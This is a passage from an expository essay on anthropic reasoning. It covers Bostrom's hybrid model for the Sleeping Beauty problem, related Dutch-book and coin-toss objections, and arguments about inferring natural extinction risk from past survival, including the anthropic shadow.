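| heads, tails | 3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| tails, heads | 3 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
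| tails, tails | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/8 |

The heads column adds up to 5/12, which is Beauty's credence in heads on waking. The Monday column adds up to 17/24, so her credence in heads given Monday is

$$\frac{5/12}{17/24}=\frac{10}{17}$$

When the researchers tell her that it is Monday, she reassigns her probabilities. Each of the four worlds contains two agent-parts who know that it is Monday, one in each week, so she gives each of the eight a probability of 1/8. Four of them are in weeks when the coin lands heads, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2.

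With three runs, the same method gives a credence in heads of 31/80 on waking, or about 0.39. As the number of runs grows, it becomes nearly certain that about half the coins land heads. About a third of the awakenings then follow heads, so the waking credence approaches 1/3. After the news, the credence is 1/2 for any number of runs.

It is strange that an independent coin toss next week should lower Beauty's credence in heads this week from 1/2 to 5/12. Bostrom regards the gradual change as a merit because it avoids a sudden jump between one run and many. He can also say that the second run changes the question, since Beauty is now partly unsure which of two actual weeks she is in. But the same reasoning applies to distant copies of her. A sufficiently large universe would contain many agent-parts in exactly Beauty's state, waking in the same experiment with their own coins, and about a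 third of them would be in heads runs. The model would then give 1/3 on waking and 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, as Elga does. So Bostrom's answer to the original puzzle holds only if the universe is too small to contain many such copies, but he argued that an infinite universe would almost certainly contain infinitely many agent-parts in any given state.

### Bets that Beauty is sure to lose

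A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Bostrom constructs one against his own model, prompted by an anonymous referee. The bookie sleeps and wakes with Beauty and takes the same drug, so he knows no more than she does. On each awakening, before either of them knows the day, he offers a bet that, if it is Monday, pays her $10 on heads and costs her $20 on tails. If it is Tuesday, no money changes hands. Her credences make this bet exactly fair. Once they both know that it is Monday, he offers her a $15 bet on tails at even odds. If she accepts both bets, she loses $5 whether the coin lands heads (10 − 15) or tails (15 − 20).

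Bostrom replies that she should refuse the first bet. The bookie does not know the day, so he has to offer it on every awakening, once after heads and twice after tails. Beauty can't tell the awakenings apart, so she will accept every time or never. Bostrom compares this to a bet that the trillionth digit of pi is not 7. You should be 90% confident that it is not, but you should refuse an even one-dollar bet if you would have to repeat it a hundred times if you were wrong, even though your confidence in the digit has not changed. Beauty knows that the drug may interfere with her reasoning, and she can refuse a bet that looks fair to limit the damage. Schwarz likewise holds that her memory loss forces her to fall short of ideal rationality.

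The comparison is imperfect. Each repetition of the bet on pi costs a dollar, but the bet on Tuesday costs nothing. Why should a void bet make any difference? It depends on how Beauty evaluates her choices. If she considers only what accepting now would bring about, then on a Tuesday it brings about nothing, and the bet is worth

$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac14\times 20+\tfrac14\times 0=0$$

so she has no reason to refuse. Under evidential decision theory, she judges a choice by what she should expect to be true if she makes it. If it is Tuesday and she accepts, she must have accepted on Monday as well and lost $20. Tails therefore costs her $20 whichever day it is, and the bet is worth

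$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac12\times 20=-5$$

Bostrom's reply works if Beauty reasons in the second way. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) describes the same pattern in an earlier Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock, aimed at everyone who answers 1/2 on waking. In Hitchcock's version, Beauty bets on tails on Sunday and on heads at each awakening. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory would refuse the heads bets. As the paper's title indicates, such a halfer is open to a different Dutch book.

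Bradley tried to rule out Bostrom's reply with bets that lose money on each awakening separately. Beauty first bets £1 at even odds that it is Monday, which she thinks probable. She then takes a bet that applies only on Monday, winning £18 on heads and losing £24 on tails. If it turns out to be Monday, she makes a third bet, winning £21 on tails and losing £21 on heads. She loses £2 on Monday whichever way the coin lands, and £1 on any Tuesday when she wakes. Bradley argues that forgetting cannot explain these losses, since each falls within a single awakening.

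But Beauty still has to accept the second bet on both awakenings or neither. An evidential decision theorist with credence 1/2 in heads would value it at minus £3 and refuse it, so Bostrom's Beauty can avoid losing money to this Dutch book too. Bradley would answer that a Dutch book matters because it exposes an inconsistency in how someone treats evidence, not because it loses them money. Before Beauty learns that it is Monday, she judges that this news would favour heads, but when she learns it, she doesn't treat it as favouring heads. Refusing the bet doesn't remove that inconsistency. Whether the inconsistency is irrational depends again on whether her credences before and after the news have to fit together.

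### Titelbaum's second coin

In 2012, Titelbaum added a second fair coin toss to the original experiment. It takes place on Tuesday, whether or not Beauty is awake, and nothing depends on the result. He asked how confident Beauty should be, when she wakes, that *today's* coin will land heads.

On the hybrid credences, H1 has probability 1/2, and in that case today's coin is Monday's and lands heads. In T1 it is Monday's and lands tails. In T2, which has probability 1/4, it is Tuesday's coin and has an even chance of landing heads. So her credence should be

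$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=\tfrac58$$

The 1/3 view gives 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. To show how odd 5/8 is, Titelbaum imagines the researchers handing Beauty the coin, assuring her that it is fair, and letting her toss it herself.

Lewis's credences on waking also lead to 5/8, but Titelbaum aims the example at double halfers because he thinks they gave up conditionalization to keep Beauty's credences in line with the chances. In his abstract on PhilPeople, he concludes that even double halfers cannot keep her credences in line with the chances for every claim about a coin toss.

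Pust, in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it embarrasses double halfers in particular. Beauty knows that today's coin is fair, which supports 1/2. She also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- With chance 1/2, only one toss takes place on a day when she is awake, and it lands heads.
- With chance 1/4, two tosses take place on such days, and one of them lands heads.
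- With chance 1/4, no toss on such a day lands heads.

If she works from these chances, she gets 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 5/8 again. When two known chances would give different credences, philosophers usually favour the one that belongs to the more specific description. Here neither description is more specific, because one describes a toss within an experiment and the other describes an experiment. Pust concludes that the chances don't favour either 1/2 or 5/8, so they support the 1/3 view no better than the double halfer's.

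In *A double-halfer embarrassment*, Ackermans (2025) replies that Pust's second calculation assumes what is in dispute. The first chance on the list is the chance that Monday's coin lands heads, and Pust has Beauty adopt it as her credence on waking. A defender of 1/3 can explain why she shouldn't. On waking, she learns that either it is Monday or Monday's coin landed tails, and according to Ackermans's dream argument, this should lower her credence in heads. Her evidence is therefore inadmissible for Monday's coin, but there is no comparable reason against using the chance for today's coin. The double halfer has to say the reverse, and Ackermans finds no argument for it.

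His explanation relies on comparing Beauty's credences with and without the information that she is awake. Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can conditionalize on a claim about "today". Ackermans answers that the comparison doesn't require anyone to update, since the two states of evidence could belong to Beauties in different possible worlds. A follower of Bostrom could still reject it, because the sharing rule sets the credences of the dreaming and the waking Beauty separately.

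Titelbaum's example uses only credences that Bostrom himself assigns, so it applies directly to his model. It is a weaker objection to him than to double halfers who want their credences to match the chances, since he had already argued that information about one's location can be inadmissible. Builes offers a similar defence, saying that he has other reasons for the view. Yet Bostrom rejected Lewis's answer because it made Beauty too confident about a fair coin that nobody had tossed, and a credence of 5/8 has the same fault to a lesser degree. Even if tails led to a million further awakenings with a new coin each day, her credence that today's coin will land heads would rise only to about 3/4, and it would return to 1/2 when she learned that it was Monday.

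### Conitzer's two coins

Conitzer (2015) gives a more damaging example in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. Under the Halfer Rule, you discard the possible worlds that your evidence excludes and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. In the example, researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday however the coins land, and forgets Monday's awakening before Tuesday's. She sees the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she can't tell which coin she is looking at. If she sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

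The probability that the coins match seems obviously to be 1/2, since one fair coin reveals nothing about whether another matches it. But when Beauty sees heads, the Halfer Rule excludes only the world in which both coins landed tails. The other three worlds get 1/3 each, and the coins match in only one of them, so her credence that they differ rises to 2/3. Seeing tails would have the same effect, so she knows on Sunday that she will come to think the coins probably differ, whatever she sees. If the researchers then tell her which day it is, that excludes one of the two worlds in which the coins differ, and her credence returns to 1/2. Bostrom cannot give his usual explanation for such predictable changes of mind, because Beauty stays awake and forgets nothing between seeing the coin and hearing the day. The 1/3 view gives 1/2 throughout, because two of the four possible awakenings with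 heads are in the world where both coins landed heads.

Bradley had used a similar case against Meacham's version of the double-halfer view. If Monday's coin lands heads, a second coin decides whether Beauty wakes in a white room or a black one. If it lands tails, she wakes in a white room on one day and a black room on the other. When she sees white, she rules out the possibility of heads and a black room. That leaves a probability of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing black would also lower it to 1/3. Before she opens her eyes, then, her credence in heads is 1/2, although she knows it will fall to 1/3 as soon as she opens them.

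Strictly speaking, these examples apply to a generalisation of Bostrom's rule. In Bostrom's own cases, every world contains at least one agent-part with Beauty's evidence, so he never has to decide what happens to the probability of a world that contains none. But the Halfer Rule is the obvious way to extend his model to such worlds, and Meacham and Builes both accept it.

Conitzer considers another extension, in which Beauty treats her present awakening as a random draw from all those that actually occur. If both coins landed heads, she was certain to see heads. If they differ, the chance was only 1/2. Her credence that they match is then

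$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/8+1/8}=\frac12$$

This is self-sampling with a wider reference class, which Bostrom's 2002 theory permits. But in the original puzzle, a random awakening is certain to be on Monday if the coin lands heads and has an even chance of being on Monday if it lands tails. The same method therefore raises Beauty's credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, which is Lewis's result. To keep 1/2 in both experiments, Bostrom would have to count all of Beauty's awakenings when she looks at a coin, and only those with her exact evidence when she learns the day.

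## What birth order and past survival say about extinction risk

In 2002, Bostrom answered the Doomsday argument by saying that nobody has to adopt the wide reference class it requires. His hybrid model gives a more definite answer. He developed it for Sleeping Beauty's awakenings, so applying it here takes some reconstruction, but the two cases have the same structure because learning your birth rank is like Beauty learning that it is Monday.

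In the earlier example, the prior credence is 10% in a total of 200 billion humans and 90% in a total of 200 trillion. Someone who doesn't know her birth rank divides each world's probability equally among the people in it, so her credence in the small total is still 10%. If she then learned her rank and conditionalized on it, that credence would rise to 99%, much as Lewis's Beauty moves from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the hybrid rule, she instead divides the prior probabilities again once she knows her rank. Each world contains exactly one person who knows that she has this rank, and that person gets all of the world's prior probability, so her credence in the small total stays at 10%.

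| Rule | Credence in the small total before learning the rank | Credence after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all humans in the class | 10% | about 99% |
| SIA | about 0.01% | 10% |
| Hybrid rule | 10% | 10% |

SIA and the hybrid rule give the same credences once we know our birth rank, though only SIA supports the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. The hybrid answer to the Doomsday argument holds up better in a large universe than the hybrid answer to Sleeping Beauty. If there were many civilisations like ours and a tenth of them had the small total number of people, each would contain one person with our birth rank, so our credence in the small total would still be 10%.

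### The cost in a large universe

The hybrid rule gets this result by counting only agent-parts with exactly the same evidence. Bostrom had already proved in 2002 what else follows from counting that way. If the reference class in his Observation Equation contains only agent-parts with the same evidence, and a world *w* contains *n* of them, each contributes $P(w)/n$ and the world contributes

$$n\times\frac{P(w)}{n}=P(w)$$

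So every world with at least one such agent-part keeps its prior probability. If two theories both guarantee that somebody makes an observation, that observation cannot change the odds between them. In a large enough universe, all theories guarantee this, so no measurement could decide between them.

Bostrom illustrates the problem with three people in separate rooms and two equally probable theories about their beards. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, while on the other, one has a black beard and two have white. You are one of the three, and you find that your beard is black. If your reference class includes all three people, your credence in the first theory rises to 2/3, as it should. If it includes only people who see a black beard, your credence stays at 1/2. With a reference class that narrow, a reading of 2.7 kelvin would not count against a theory on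 which the background radiation is 3.1 kelvin.

Widening the class slightly, to include agent-parts whose readings differ a little from yours, is enough to fix this. If the true temperature is 2.7, most of them read 2.7 as you do. If it is 3.1, the few who read anything near 2.7 are deluded, and their readings are scattered. Your exact reading is therefore much more typical of the class if the true temperature is 2.7. The wider class doesn't bring back the Doomsday argument, because it adds only people with slightly different birth ranks, who exist whichever total is correct.

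A wider reference class can, however, change the hybrid answer to Sleeping Beauty. If Beauty's class on Monday evening includes the agent-parts who have not heard what day it is, the Observation Equation gives heads a credence of 3/5 instead of 1/2. When Bostrom discussed Beauty in 2002, he called it "unwise" to count only indistinguishable agent-parts. So he can reject the Doomsday argument without using the narrowest class, but his later answer to Sleeping Beauty relies on that class or one close to it.

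In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) favour large reference classes. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person in a random draw from the reference class. In their example, Alice knows that she was born in Wales but doesn't know how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts with a uniform prior for the Welsh share of the two populations, her birthplace raises her credence that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. They argue that adding the rest of Britain and North America to the class would introduce more unknown proportions without changing what she learns about the original ones. They say that, in general, the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions if the class is large enough for the question.

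With the Doomsday numbers, their formula gives 99% again. Someone with our birth rank exists whether the total number of humans is small or large, but a random draw from all humans is a thousand times more likely to pick that person if the total is small. A reference class large enough for a question about all humans presumably has to include people in the far future, a step Bostrom considers optional.

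### Tegmark and Bostrom on cosmic catastrophes

Our survival so far might also tell us something about extinction. Physicists used it to argue that particle accelerators are safe. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays striking the Earth and the Moon cause more energetic collisions than any accelerator could. If such collisions could trigger a disaster, one should have happened during the last 4.5 billion years. A later report on the collider at Brookhaven in the United States compared it with natural collisions in a similar way. It considered three dangers:

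- a black hole that swallows the Earth
- a "strangelet", a particle that converts ordinary matter into a different form
- vacuum decay, in which space itself drops to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, an extended version of their paper in *Nature*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue that we cannot infer from our survival that we are safe. All observers find that their planet has survived, however rare survival is. They say that our existence does not even seem to rule out the hypothesis that catastrophes typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years and that we have been extremely lucky.

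To avoid this bias, they look for observations that could have turned out differently even though we survived. We could have seen a neighbouring planet turn into a black hole or strange matter, but none has. Stars more than 10 billion years old are common, and they should capture dangerous particles more easily than planets do. Astronomers also measure the rates of asteroid impacts and stellar explosions directly. None of these checks applies to vacuum decay, because its bubble travels at the speed of light and would destroy us the moment we could see it.

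For vacuum decay, they use the date at which the Earth formed. Suppose decay strikes a region at a constant rate, once every τ years on average. The probability that the region survives for a time *t* is then $e^{-t/\tau}$. Observers who live on a planet that formed at time $t_p$ after the Big Bang, and who took a further time $t_o$ to appear, need the region to survive for $t_p+t_o$. That probability splits into two factors:

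$$e^{-(t_p+t_o)/\tau}=e^{-t_p/\tau}\times e^{-t_o/\tau}$$

If the time observers take to appear does not depend on when their planet formed, the second factor has the same average effect on every formation date and drops out. The formation dates that observers find are therefore distributed as

$$f^*(t_p)\propto f(t_p)\,e^{-t_p/\tau}$$

where *f* is the rate at which habitable planets form. Frequent decay would mean that most observers live on planets that formed early. For example, if τ were one billion years, the exponential factor would make a planet that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang count about 55 times less than one that formed 4 billion years earlier.

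The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of *f* from simulations, Tegmark and Bostrom calculate the probability that observers would find a date at least that late. It is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that nature produces the dangerous kind of collision at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below $10^{-12}$ a year and call it "reassuringly small".

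These limits apply only to natural catastrophes that would permanently sterilise the planet. They do not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or other disasters that depend on human technology, so they are not a bound on the risk of human extinction in general.

The argument applies self-sampling, because it treats us as random observers from all habitable planets. It would fail under the hybrid rule in a large enough universe. Every agent-part with our exact evidence lives on a planet that formed when ours did, so we could learn nothing about τ from the date.

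### Kent's objections

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disputes the use of the formation date, pointing out that most catastrophes can destroy only a planet that already exists. An asteroid cannot hit the Earth before the Earth forms, and a black hole that passed through earlier would probably have moved on. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to last long enough for observers as one that formed early. In that case, the factor $e^{-t_p/\tau}$ is unjustified, and the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the level of risk.

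The objection is sound for asteroids, black holes and strangelets, but not for vacuum decay. A bubble that passed through our region before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming, so the time before formation counts. The extended version acknowledges Kent and others for spotting loopholes in the first. It applies the late-formation argument only to vacuum decay and uses evidence from the planets and stars for the other dangers. It adds that the limit for vacuum decay is conservative, because a bubble could start anywhere in the region from which light has had time to reach us. That region grows with time, so early planets would have an even greater advantage.

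Kent also objects to the accelerator figure. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, he says, the Brookhaven report shows only that accelerators are ten times safer than nature, not a thousand. Those assumptions may be unlikely, but a bound as low as $10^{-12}$ requires their probability to be small compared with $10^{-12}$, and nobody had shown that it was. Tegmark and Bostrom say only that their figure holds if the factor of a thousand is correct. Kent also denies that one chance in a trillion is reassuring when the loss includes everyone alive and all future generations. He says that accepting that risk would be far out of line with established policy on radiation and other hazards.

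### The anthropic shadow

A supervolcanic eruption might kill everyone or might leave survivors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extend the argument about survival to catastrophes of this kind. Suppose one had a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and our ancestors had a probability *Q* of surviving it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is

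$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

They divide *P* by this to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

$$\eta=\frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

"Anthropic Shadow" uses the example of an eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. It supposes that such an eruption has a probability of 0.5 in a million years and that humans have a probability of 0.1 of surviving it. Out of a hundred planets like ours, fifty would have no eruption, and observers would survive on five of the other fifty. Of the 55 planets that still had observers, five would have an eruption in their past, which is one in eleven. An observer who took 1/11 as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As the probability of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. The paper concludes that the historical record should give us no confidence in estimates for events that would certainly kill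 everyone, and it criticises Hut and Rees for relying on that record.

The anthropic shadow is the range of past catastrophes that nobody could find in the record because they would have prevented observers from existing. The effect is strongest for large, recent events. For example, we could never find traces of an object 100 kilometres wide that hit the Earth in the last million years. Ćirković and colleagues see a possible sign of the shadow in the scarcity of large, young craters, though such craters would also be scarce if large impacts are rare. They expect less bias when the evidence comes from beyond the Earth, as it does for passing stars. Like Tegmark and Bostrom, they focus mainly on natural risks.

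*A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the anthropic shadow and argues that if our past survival was mostly luck, a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue. A small disturbance by humans might then set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. The paper applies this idea to runaway global warming. It also estimates that in most plausible cases the shadow shortens the Earth's habitable future by only one or two orders of magnitude, leaving at least millions of years.

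### Whether survival counts as evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but denies that it reveals an underestimate. If the true probability is 1/2, survivors should expect to find eruptions in about one period in eleven. But we need to reason in the other direction, estimating the true probability given that we find eruptions in one period in eleven.

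An equation in the 2010 paper itself, the seventh, provides the answer. Let α be the probability of a catastrophe in each of *N* periods and β the probability that a catastrophe is lethal. The probability that observers survive and find *k* catastrophes in their past is

$$P(k,O\mid\alpha,\beta)=\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}(1-\beta)^k$$

If we know β, the survival factor $(1-\beta)^k$ is the same for every value of α, so it cancels when we compare them. This leaves the ordinary formula for estimating a coin's probability of heads, which favours the observed frequency, *k*/*N*. Not knowing β makes no difference, provided our prior beliefs about α and β are independent. The 2010 paper assumes this independence when it later calculates a joint distribution for α and β. That calculation counts survival as evidence, so it does not bias the estimate of α.

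The bias appears only if we leave survival out of the evidence. Suppose there were eleven periods with one eruption, and each eruption had a 90% chance of being lethal. The evidence bears on the rates 1/11 and 1/2 as follows:

| Evidence | Favoured rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Observers survived all eleven periods | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| The record shows one eruption, given that they survived | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
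| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

Thomas argues that believers in the shadow attend to the evidence in the middle row and neglect the much stronger evidence from survival.

They might reply that survival is not evidence for us, since we could not have observed anything else. To test this, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's record. She could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, so she should treat its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about both planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change what they infer about the eruption rate.

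Thomas also reconsiders the wide-holed fishing net from *Anthropic Bias*. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are evidence that there are no small fish. He thinks our existence is similarly evidence against frequent lethal eruptions, because they would have made it unlikely.

This is convincing if the Earth is the only planet that matters. In a universe with very many inhabited planets, somebody survives at any eruption rate, and the answer depends on the reference class:

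- If we count only observers at our own stage of history, each on a planet that has survived eleven periods, survival drops out. The evidence favours 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, as the shadow requires.
- If we count observers at every stage, and assume constant populations and no other cause of extinction, a Doomsday-style shift reduces the 72 to about 13, but the evidence still favours 1/11.
- Under SIA, it favours 1/11 by the full 72 to 1.
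- Under the hybrid rule, the record tells us nothing about the rate, since somebody has our exact evidence either way.

In 2002, Bostrom held that scientifically rigorous applications of anthropic reasoning work for a wide range of reference classes, while paradoxical ones need a special class. By that standard, the anthropic shadow is as weak as the Doomsday argument. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on contested choices about when credences should match known chances, and he notes that the earlier papers on the shadow did not discuss these choices.

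Thomas finds the same mistake in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which is about a million times more probable if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. The three researchers worried that a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to examine its past, so they also calculated how much evidence our survival would provide if we took the arrival of such observers for granted. In the extreme case where observers need the full 200,000 years, it would provide none. Thomas replies that the arrival of observers is itself evidence of low risk, and when he includes it, he recovers the original estimate.

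By the same reasoning, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need the Earth's formation date, because in their model the time at which a planet would form does not depend on the rate of decay. The universe around us has survived for about 13.7 billion years, which would have a probability of at most 5% if τ were below about 4.5 billion years. That survival alone gives a stronger limit on vacuum decay than their limit of 2.5 billion years.
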